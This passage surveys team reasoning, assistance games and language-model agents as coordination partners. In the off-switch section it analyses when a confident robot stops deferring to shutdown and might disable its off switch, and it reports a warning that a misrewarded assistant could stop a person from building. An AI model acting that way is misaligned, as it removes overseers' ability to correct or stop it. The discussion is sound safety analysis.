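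Ordinary people have little trouble with the game. In *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) report an experiment in which 56 students played two versions, one with money payoffs in the ratio 10:1 and the other with a ratio of 10:9. In each version, 54 of them chose the better option. The puzzle is what reasoning leads people to choose it.

### Asking what we should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach, among others, think the trouble comes from the question each player asks. Standard game theory has Ana ask "what should I do, given what she will do?" In team reasoning, she asks "what should we do?" and then does her part. Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument, which in Ana's case goes like this:

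1. She and her friend are the members of a group.
2. It is common knowledge between them that each identifies with the group, meaning that she thinks of the two of them as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge that each wants the group to do as well as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that both shopping for soup is the one best combination.
5. So Ana should shop for soup.

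Ana doesn't need to estimate p, because her friend's likely choice isn't one of the premises. She compares the values of the four combinations of choices (10, 5, 0 and 0), picks the best combination and buys her half of it. She can't choose this way if two combinations tie for best, as they would if leek and tomato soup were equally good.

Gold and Sugden also use team reasoning to define shared intention. They argue that other accounts struggle to tell partners from people who have merely adapted to each other. Suppose two people repeatedly meet over a resource. If they share it, each gets 2. If one demands everything and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0. If both demand everything, they fight and get −5 each. Everyone knows that the first person always demands everything and the second always backs down. Each intends to do his part and relies on the other's intention, and all of this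 is common knowledge. Gold and Sugden think the core of Bratman's account would count this as a shared intention, although one person is just taking what he can. Bratman's further conditions, such as being willing to help, would exclude it, but they object that these conditions rely on an understanding of cooperation that he hasn't analysed.

On their view, an intention is collective if it came from team reasoning, so the same behaviour can occur with or without a collective intention. If Ana and her friend each assume the other is equally likely to buy for soup or salad, buying for soup has an expected value of 5 and buying for salad 2.5. Both therefore buy for soup, but they have no collective intention.

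This handles the bully case well, but it makes whether an intention is shared depend heavily on how it began. Two commuters might each work out that sharing a car would save money, agree to do it, and drive together for years. They seem to share an intention even if neither ever asked what "we" should do. Gold and Sugden treat Bratman's account as complementary to theirs, since a commitment to a joint activity can set up the group that then reasons about the details. Team reasoning is more convincing as an explanation of how partners settle those details than as a test of whether they are partners.

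### Simpler explanations

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed the principle that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than the others, players choose it. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, object that this principle is arbitrary, because classical game theory doesn't explain why anyone would choose the better equilibrium.

People trying to coordinate don't always choose an option with the highest payoff. In one game, two players must pick the same option to score, choosing from three worth 10 and one worth 9, with little to distinguish the 10s. The most common choice seems to be the 9. This is sensible because two people who each pick one of the 10s at random will match only a third of the time, for an average payoff of about 3.3.

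Limited-depth reasoning is a more serious rival explanation. Some players may choose at random. Others assume that their partner chooses at random and pick the best reply. Still others expect partners of both kinds, and so on. In Ana's game, a random partner chooses soup with probability 1/2, above the 1/3 threshold, so every player who doesn't choose at random chooses soup, without any notion of "we". The students' choices are also consistent with this explanation. Even with payoffs of 10 and 9, the threshold is 9/19, or about 47%, so the better option is still the best reply to a random partner.

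Bardsley and Ule therefore tested a game, suggested by the economist Herbert Gintis, in which the two explanations predict different choices. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If they match, each wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two numbers. A team would choose 10. But against a partner who picks at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average, while choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2, the smallest average loss possible.

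The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, and the results were inconsistent with players assuming their partner chose at random. In harder versions of the game, a few choices did look like replies to a random partner. Neither theory explained all of the variation.

People may reason differently in different games. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested team reasoning against another version of limited-depth reasoning, in which players expect their partner to be drawn to whatever stands out. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported limited-depth reasoning. So team reasoning is probably one of the ways people coordinate, but it is hard to say how common it is outside the laboratory.

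### What makes the problem ours

Ana can use team reasoning to work out what to do once she thinks of the two of them as a group, but it doesn't explain why she should think of them that way. In Bacharach's view, whether she does depends on how she frames the situation, which she doesn't choose. He proposed in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006) that a "we" frame is more likely to come to mind when people can see that acting separately might leave them with a worse outcome than they could reach together.

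Bacharach applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When people play it once, anonymously and for money, typically 40% to 50% cooperate. Bacharach's explanation is that some players frame the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me". This fits the results, but without an independent way to tell which frame each player had, it could fit almost any percentage.

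Petersson discusses the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's assumption that people can rationally choose to switch between an individual perspective and a collective one, where they reason as a team. In Hi-Lo, it is hard to see which perspective Ana would make that choice from. If she is thinking only for herself, switching doesn't make her friend any more likely to buy leeks, so it gives her no new reason to buy them. If she is thinking for both of them, she has already switched.

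In Sugden's version, which gives more weight to assurance, Ana commits to team reasoning but acts on it only if she has reason to believe that her friend does the same. She might get that reason from experience, just as people come to expect strangers to give each other directions after seeing it often. But if Ana has good evidence that her friend will choose soup, p is well above 1/3, and she can choose soup by ordinary individual reasoning.

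In a related objection, the philosopher Roth argues that for team reasoning to be fundamentally different from individual reasoning, it must be rational to believe that one's partner is also a team reasoner even when that belief is not based on evidence. That is an odd kind of belief to rely on. A defender could concede that the two kinds of reasoning are less different and say that team reasoning explains why there is a pattern of soup-buying for Ana to learn from.

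### Hares, stags and gummy bears

In a stag hunt, one option is safe, because a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. If Ana could make salad by herself and get 5 whatever her friend did, soup would be worth the risk only if p were above 0.5. If the salad were worth 8, p would have to be above 0.8.

In *Coordination of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in a Stag Hunt Game*, Bullinger, Wyman and colleagues (2011) gave pairs of chimpanzees the choice of leaving the low-value food each was already eating to try for a better one that took two to get. A chimpanzee that tried alone lost both foods. The pairs went for the better food together in 91% of trials, though they hardly communicated. Apparently, one took the risk and went first, and the other followed.

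In *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game* (2014), Duguid, Wyman and colleagues gave 20 pairs of four-year-olds the same problem, with puffed rice as the hare and gummy bears as the stag. The children did as well as the chimpanzees and also seldom communicated before deciding. The researchers then made the game riskier for 10 chimpanzees and 24 new pairs of children. They made the hare reward better, removed the sounds that announced the stag, and in half the trials put up a barrier so that partners couldn't see each other until both had reached the stag.

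| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee pairs that both went for the stag | 91% | 53% |
| Child pairs that both went for the stag | about 96% | 85% |
| Trials where a chimpanzee communicated before either left its hare | 0% | 0% |
| Trials where a child communicated before either left her hare | 4% | 48% |

The drop in the children's success was not statistically significant. When the children spoke about the game before deciding, they mostly gave information their partner needed, such as "the balls are there!" (the gummy bears were now inside red balls). Once they had left their hares, they were more likely to give orders, such as "Hurry up!"

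The chimpanzees became worse at coordinating in the riskier game, not just more cautious. One went for the stag while the other stayed behind in 32% of trials, compared with 7% before. In preliminary tests, each had left its hare when a partner was waiting at the stag and stayed when there was no partner, so ignorance of the rules doesn't easily explain the failures. However, Duguid and colleagues changed the value of the hare and the available information at the same time, so the results don't show which mattered more.

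People can sometimes coordinate without words. In *Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game* (Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012), four-year-olds played with an adult and cooperated more if she had looked them in the eye and smiled before they chose.

### Four equally good boxes

In a stag hunt, the stag is an obvious target. Duguid, Wyman and colleagues (2020), in *The strategies used by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*, used a task without one. Two partners stood on either side of a row of four boxes, and each pressed one button. Both got a reward if they chose the same box, and every box was equally good. They could see each other, communicate freely and take turns to press.

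In their first session with a partner, the chimpanzees matched in 30% of trials on average, compared with the 25% expected if both chose at random. Seven of the eight original pairs eventually coordinated reliably, usually by settling on one box, but the chimpanzees had to start again when the researchers changed their partners. A typical pair took about 11 sessions of 10 trials. The chimpanzees solved the problem faster when one animal could press both buttons itself, taking a median of 4 sessions compared with 10 for pairs, so much of the difficulty seems to have come from having a partner.

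Four-year-olds reached a similar standard in a median of three sessions of only five trials with their first partner, and in two sessions, the minimum possible, with later partners. They often moved from box to box. In 73% of trials, one child pressed more than a second after the other, which would have given the second child time to see the first child's choice. The chimpanzees' presses were this far apart in 44% of trials. The children communicated in 26% of trials and the chimpanzees in 3%.

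Two chimpanzees in this game have no conflict of interest, yet at first they do hardly better than chance. Children succeed, but their success isn't clear evidence of team reasoning. A child who watches her partner press a button and then presses the matching one needs only to want the reward and know how the box works. About 40% of the pairs of children never communicated about the task, and some may simply have repeated whatever worked last time, as the chimpanzees seem to have done. Pointing at a box before either child has chosen is better evidence that a child sees the choice as a joint one.

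### Planning for an imagined "we"

Computer scientists and psychologists have built models of agents that reason much as Gold and Sugden describe. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (2016), Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled an agent that infers from its partner's behaviour whether the partner is cooperating or competing. To cooperate, the agent works out what a single agent controlling both players would do, then carries out its own part.

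Suppose Ana plans this way, using the noisy choice rule from inverse planning with β = 0.5. The weights are exp(5) ≈ 148 for both choosing soup, exp(2.5) ≈ 12 for both choosing salad, and 1 for each mismatch, so she chooses soup with a probability of about 92%. If she had reasoned alone about a partner who chooses by coin toss, her expected reward would have been 5 for soup and 2.5 for salad, and under the same rule she would have chosen soup with a probability of about 78%.

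Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with people playing simple video games in pairs. When the model's agents played repeatedly, they learned from each other's choices and could develop norms of cooperation.

Planning for a "we" doesn't settle a tie, such as the one between leek soup and tomato soup. Later "Imagined We" models deal with ties by having each agent also infer what "we" are trying to do from what both have done so far. Suppose both women start out thinking there is a 50% chance that "we" are making each soup, and that a cook is 60% likely to reach for a leek if "we" are making leek soup and 40% likely if "we" are making tomato soup. Ana happens to pick up a leek, and both women see it. Both now put leek soup at 60%, so Ana's friend is more likely to reach for a leek too. If she does, the probability of leek soup rises to 69%. In simulations, hunters that reasoned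 this way could settle on one of several equally good targets without talking.

This is the same calculation the onlooker used to infer Ana's goal, but applied to a goal that neither woman had when she walked in. It also requires each woman to see what the other does, and both to treat it as evidence about the same "we". Neither condition is met when they are in separate shops. Two machines with the same reward function could both calculate that leek soup and tomato soup are each worth 10. If one then broke the tie alphabetically and the other by price, one might buy leeks and the other tomatoes, and they would get no reward.

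## Assistance games: AI systems that learn what a person wants

Hi-Lo shows that two players who get the same reward can fail to coordinate even when both know exactly what earns it. In an assistance game, a person and a machine get the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine has to learn this while helping.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described an early version, in which an assistant watches someone whose goal it can't see and chooses actions that should help. It treats that person as part of its surroundings, who behaves in a certain way whatever the assistant does. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the person is a second player, who can choose actions partly for their effect on the machine. Both versions are now usually called "assistance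 games".

### The model

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states *S*, such as where the pot, the bowl and the leeks are;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, such as "soup" and "salad";
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and θ;
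- a starting distribution over states and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The person's policy π_H (her rule for choosing actions) can depend on θ, while the machine's policy π_R can depend only on what it has seen. Their joint expected return is

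J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t of the game. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in one such pair the players need only the current state and the machine's belief about θ, apart from the person's own knowledge of θ. In Ana's kitchen, that belief is a single number, the probability of soup.

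The robot should help a person get what she wants without adopting her preferences as its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that watches Ana every morning will learn that she wants coffee, and should use that knowledge to help her get it.

### When to ask

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sums up the approach in three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

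An assistant built this way will sometimes ask questions, even if nobody programmed a rule about when to ask. Suppose it assigns probability p to Ana making soup. Fetching the pot is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Asking her is worth 9, because the interruption subtracts 1 but the assistant is then sure to fetch the right thing. It should ask until p passes 0.95, when fetching the pot becomes worth more than 9. After Ana takes an onion, p is 0.8 and fetching the pot is worth only 6, so the assistant asks. If it had waited until she boiled water, p would have been 0.96 and fetching the pot would have been worth 9.2, so it would have fetched the pot without asking.

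The threshold depends on the costs and on how reliable Ana's answers are.

| Situation | Ask until p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A question costs 1 and a mistake costs 10 | 0.95 |
| A question costs 5 | 0.75 |
| A mistake costs 100 | 0.991 |
| Ana's answer is wrong one time in ten | 0.85 |

In the last case, following her answer is worth only 9 − 1 − 1 = 7, so the assistant has less reason to ask. An assistant may therefore rarely ask because it is sure of what Ana wants or because it expects little from her answers.

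### A reason to teach

Ana also has a reason to help the assistant understand her, because she benefits when it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to a person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If a robot that initially knows nothing about her preferences sees her do this, and assumes she is acting as she would alone, it learns only that she prefers paperclips. It then makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

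Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would if no machine were watching. The example shows why a person who knows she has a helper may act differently, and why a helper that expects this may learn more from her actions.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan while it is still uncertain about the goal, so for years researchers worked with tiny ones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a much larger game based on Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. Only the person sees the plan of the house. The person and the assistant each get +1 when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and −1 when either does so incorrectly. The game has more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

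Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards it collects. The agent could easily build a house when it was given the plan, but it hardly helped when it wasn't. The reward was very noisy, since it also depended on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about a block could turn out wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO struggled because the agent had to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early on, the clearest lesson was that placing blocks usually loses points, so the agent ended up building almost nothing.

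AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure like the one in AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants with a simulated person on houses not in the training data.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
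|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO with extra training signals | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off during testing, so its advantage came from what it had learned, not from extra computation.

They also ran a study with human players, who each built the same house several times. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the players gave AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, an expert human assistant 4.0, and an assistant trained to imitate the expert 1.7. The players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had placed several blocks wrongly and the player broke one or two, it would remove the others itself.

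The comparison with the imitator is less impressive than it looks, because the imitator learned from only nine recorded games with the expert, after initial training on simulated players. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's ratings, because it didn't fit the game easily. The study shows that assistance games can work at this scale when the goal is a fixed plan and the program can check every block against it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with messages as actions and a second model judging whether the user's task is complete.

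### Agreeing on what an action means

In the office supplies example, making one of each works as a signal only if the robot interprets it correctly. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for a blue object seems natural, but using it to ask for a red one would earn the same reward if both players expected it. The best pair of policies in the 2016 paper is what the person and robot could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, but Ana and a newly delivered robot have had no chance to coordinate.

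Two theoretical papers from July 2026 address this problem. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) consider a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes, either with both new blocks at the side or with one at the side and one on top, added in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.25.

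She puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes she acts as she would alone, so it expects this move every time if she wants the first shape and half the time if she wants the second. Its probability for the first shape rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. It still considers the second shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and gets the shape wrong. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have been sure of the second shape and put its block at the side, with the same result. If a literal robot starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape here, neither placement can prevent the mistake.

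A pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses her block partly to inform it. Putting the block on top would have made clear that she wanted the second shape, so when she puts it at the side, the robot infers that she wants the first. If the person is perfectly rational, this robot gets the shape right whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it corrigible, meaning that the person can correct it. They prove that a single round of this reasoning is enough for the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They checked this by calculation on the block example, without human participants.

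In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the players learn a convention over many rounds. The person's preference can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action and the reward. The number of possible pairs of policies grows very quickly with the number of preferences and actions. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions per player, there are 5^15 pairs, or about 30 billion.

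Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the person and the assistant separate learning methods. The person's method seldom changes its policy, which gives the assistant's method time to adapt. Over many rounds, the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every such game. This limit applies to the worst case, which is much harder than a kitchen with two dishes.

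### A common reward and a joint goal

The assistant infers whether Ana wants soup or salad, but its designer gave it the goal of helping her by making her reward its own. In the terms used earlier, the designer set the assistant's weight on Ana's reward to 1. Russell wrote in Scientific American, in an earlier statement of his principles, that the machine "has no purpose of its own".

A small change to the reward can change an assistant's motive. In some of their PPO experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, to make the reward signal less noisy. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead. The assistant might predict the person's intended house equally well under either reward.

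Laidlaw and colleagues call the house the players' "shared goal". The assistant meets part of Tomasello's definition of a joint goal, but in most respects it is more like the fetcher than the fellow cook.

Only Ana's preferences determine θ. A fellow cook who is tired of soup can say so and expect her own preference to count. The assistant has no preferences of its own about what to eat or cook, so it might propose salad only because it thinks Ana would like it better.

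If the assistant asks Ana "soup or salad?" and she answers "soup", both can know what she wants, and each knows that the other knows. But their common ground is then about Ana's goal rather than a joint goal. The model can also include a wish for company, because the reward may depend on both players' actions. If Ana likes having someone chop beside her, the assistant will chop, but only for as long as she wants to cook together.

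Suppose Ana puts down her knife halfway through and goes upstairs. In the basic model θ never changes, so the assistant can't explain her leaving as a change in her preferences. It may instead infer that it was wrong about her wanting soup, or that she expects the assistant to finish cooking. It may ask her, clear up or carry on, depending on what it expects to be best for her. It would urge her to come back only if it thought she would welcome that. If the neighbour brings soup, the outcome is worse for the assistant only if it is worse for Ana.

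In an assistance game, neither player has obligations to the other. Unlike a partner in one of Gilbert's joint commitments, Ana can send the assistant away at any time without its agreement. When the assistant finds that the leeks are rotten, it will tell Ana only if the news would help her more than the interruption would bother her, whereas partners with a joint persistent goal would be committed to telling each other regardless.

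The mathematics resembles team reasoning in one way, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of policies by imagining a single coordinator who gives each player a policy. But the coordinator is only a device for calculating. Ana hasn't agreed to a plan with anyone, and the plan serves whatever she wants, so the result is very well coordinated help.

A shared reward function isn't enough to show that two players have a joint goal. An assistant can still be a useful product without one, since someone who wants a pot may be happy with a fetcher.

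### Deference that fades

Assistance games appeal to safety researchers partly because a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its planned action and let a person switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which Nature chooses the action's value and only the person learns it.

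Suppose the assistant is about to put the soup pot on the stove, and it believes with probability p that Ana is making soup. Putting the pot on is worth +10 if she is and −10 if she isn't, so acting at once is worth 20p − 10 on average. The assistant could instead wait for Ana to allow the action or stop it, and stopping it is worth 0. If Ana never makes a mistake, waiting is worth 10p. This is 10(1 − p) more than acting at once, so waiting is better unless the assistant is certain that she is making soup. But if Ana makes the wrong decision one time in ten, waiting is worth only 10p − 1.

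| Probability of soup | Act at once | Wait, if Ana is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.96 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 8.99 |

In the last column, the assistant waits at 0.8 but not at 0.96. In general, it stops deferring once its confidence about the pot exceeds Ana's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off with a subtler model, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Even if Ana is never wrong, an assistant that is already certain gains nothing by waiting, so any delay would be a reason not to wait.

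Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The danger is that an assistant can be confident and wrong. If it never considered pasta, it could be 96% sure that Ana wants soup and go ahead just when she most needs to be able to stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve this problem by making the assistant doubt everything. Extra doubt makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Their model assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the off switch, find out the value, and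 then decide for itself.

There are two partial replies. First, a robot that is sure of a person's preferences can still have a reason to defer to her, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, she can have information that it lacks. An assistant may know exactly what Ana wants but not know that the pot is cracked. Second, people's preferences change. If Ana's answer about tonight's dinner doesn't tell the assistant what she will want tomorrow, as in the game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the assistant will be uncertain again the next day. Both replies depend on designers making the assistant uncertain about the right things.

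### A mistaken model of the person

The assistant learns about Ana only through its assumptions about how her actions depend on her preferences. If those assumptions are wrong, more evidence can make it more confident in a false conclusion. One response is to use better assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve assistance games that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational.

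The Minecraft study shows how much assumptions about human behavior matter. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated players with real ones. After five minutes alone, the real players had completed 42% of the house on average. A simulated player trained with PPO to score as highly as possible completed 96%, and one that only imitated recorded players completed 17%. The model they chose combined imitation with planning and completed 44%. It also predicted individual actions far better than the PPO player. But the recordings came from only five people, and the model might still mispredict someone who builds in an unusual way.

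Some researchers have objected that pragmatic robots are especially vulnerable because they assume that people are trying to teach them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such robots respond more to what a person does, which gives her more control even when the robot's model of her is inaccurate. Their example suggests that this reply is only partly right. Suppose the person wants one block at the side and one on top, and isn't thinking about the robot. She may well start with the side, since the order doesn't matter to her. The pragmatic robot takes this as a signal for the other shape and builds the wrong thing. A literal robot that started with even odds would make the same mistake, because it would conclude that the other shape was twice as likely. But a literal robot that correctly started out 75% sure of her shape would have got it right. A robot's responsiveness therefore gives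 the person control only if she knows how the robot will interpret her actions, or has time to find out.

### Values that don't fit on one scale

Assistance games also assume that a person has a reward function, and can represent uncertainty only about which one it is. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that there may be no such function for human values as a whole. It relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy cannot be measured on a common scale.

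Suppose Ana can't decide between cooking for her sister and helping a friend who has just lost his job. An assistant that models her choice as a noisy comparison of two numbers, one for the value of each evening, will infer that she values them about equally. A small bonus, such as a free dessert with the dinner, should then lead her to choose the dinner. But she may be just as torn with the dessert as without it. In that case she isn't simply indifferent, and no pair of numbers describes her preferences well.

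Spizzirri accepts that machines that defer to human correction are a real improvement on machines with a fixed target, and that a closed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor. Fetching pots is clearly such a case. Berlin's view is controversial, and people do make hard choices, which a defender could take as evidence of an underlying ranking. Even if Berlin is right, an assistant could leave such decisions to Ana. Spizzirri objects that deferring on every decision doesn't scale, but it might be manageable if only a few decisions are of this kind.

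The more practical difficulty is that the basic model gives the assistant little reason to leave these decisions to Ana. If it takes her hesitation to mean that the two evenings are worth almost the same to her, it will conclude that she would lose almost nothing if it chose for her. It would then start on the dinner rather than interrupt her with a question that reduces the reward by 1. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it a way to represent that a choice matters to her even though she can't rank the options.

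## How language-model agents behave as partners

In an assistance game, designers write the machine's goal into its reward, whereas a language-model agent usually gets its goal in words. It may also be told whom it is working with, and its training affects how it responds. To find out whether such an agent infers its partner's goals, helps with them or shares them, researchers have to observe it with a partner. Most have paired agents with each other rather than with people, and several used models that were already old when the results came out.

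### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want "theory of mind". Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, divide it into literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward that the best response would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

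Language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. In separate prompts, the models were asked to predict the partner's moves. The points in the table are calculated from the reported regret.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points in 100 rounds | Points if it had acted on its predictions |
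|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 3 | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 46 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 93 | 46 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 92 | 96 |

Llama-2, a model from 2023, could predict that its partner would play rock again, but scored hardly better than someone choosing at random. When Riemer and his colleagues gave Llama-3 70B the partner's actual next move, it still did worse than a simple program that had to learn the game from scratch. The distilled DeepSeek-R1, a small model trained to reason at length, played very well but predicted its partner's moves badly. It also played rock-paper-scissors badly against a partner that responded to its moves.

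In Ana's kitchen, Llama-2 would be like a person who wants to help and says soup is 96% likely, but then picks the pot or the bowl at random. The argument about weights depended on the assumption that an agent acts on its beliefs, so that only its motives determine whether it helps or hinders. These models often didn't act on their predictions, even when doing so would have benefited them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". A language-model agent's failure to help therefore doesn't show that it lacks a motive to help.

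### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, in a simulated house. Usually two or three agents had to move objects or open things. Each agent could enter only some rooms, had private information, and could send only a few messages. Afterwards the researchers asked the agents about each other's knowledge, for example what state a teammate thought the fridge was in. They kept only tasks that agents could complete when given all the information, so the failures shouldn't come from trouble finding or carrying things.

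No model completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts, while the models answered 45.0% of the questions correctly on average. In single attempts, which make for a fairer comparison, they completed about 5% of the tasks, still far below their score on the questions. But a program wrote the tasks using examples from an existing pool, and for the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. Choosing examples this way will make agents look worse at acting than they usually are.

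On the standard tasks, which drew on somewhat fewer failures, Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both, and o3 still did better on the questions (34.2%) than on the tasks (12.5%). So newer models can adapt to a partner better than the 2023 models did in a much simpler game, but how well a model reports what a partner knows can still differ from how well it acts on that knowledge, and some models now do better at acting while others do better at reporting.

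The researchers read 40 failures and judged that 37 were failures to coordinate who knew what. In seven, an agent had a fact that its partner needed but sent it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its part but never made sure that the news reached a teammate who needed it. Partners with a joint persistent goal would be committed to sending at least some of these messages.

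Reasoning more deeply about a partner can also make coordination worse. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two agents repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, without communicating. Both scored 5 points in a round if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same. An agent at depth 0 ignores its partner's reasoning and picks, say, A. An agent at depth 1 assumes its partner is at depth 0, so it picks B. An agent at depth 2 assumes its partner is at depth 1, so it picks A. Pairs at neighbouring depths scored the maximum of 75 points. When agents could remember only the previous round, pairs at the same depth, or at depths 0 and 2, scored 0.

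Mu and colleagues' solution was an agent that estimates its partner's depth from past rounds and adjusts to it. This improves the agent's predictions of its partner but doesn't change the pair's goal. Both agents had the same reward in every condition, including those where they scored nothing.

### Changing what an agent wants

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) varied agents' motives separately from their reasoning about beliefs and desires. Two agents had up to five rounds to divide $10. In each round, one proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. If they never agreed, both got nothing. Each agent was told to be greedy, fair or selfless. The paper calls these motives "prosocial beliefs", but they work more like instructions about what to want. Agents also either reasoned step by step, reasoned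 about their own beliefs and desires, their partner's or both, or did not reason at all. The 2,700 games used six models that are now old, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

Yadav and colleagues compared the agents' results with the shares they expected from people of each kind, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer. The agents almost always chose strategies that fitted their instructions, but the greedy and selfless ones got less extreme shares than expected. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences moderated them.

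Their main analysis suggested that reasoning about minds brought agents closer to the expected behaviour. But the 2,700 games weren't independent of each other, and when the researchers allowed for this, most of the effects of reasoning did not hold up. The effects of the instructions largely did. (A correction in October 2026 concerned a different analysis, of whether agents come closer to the expected behaviour when their strategy fits their instructions. In nearly all cases they do.)

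These results fit the view that understanding a partner and caring about her are separate. Even if the effects of reasoning had held up, they wouldn't have shown that reasoning about a partner makes agents kinder, because a greedy agent comes closer to its expected behaviour by keeping more. But every agent was told how generous to be, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reasoning about a partner would make an agent more generous without such an instruction.

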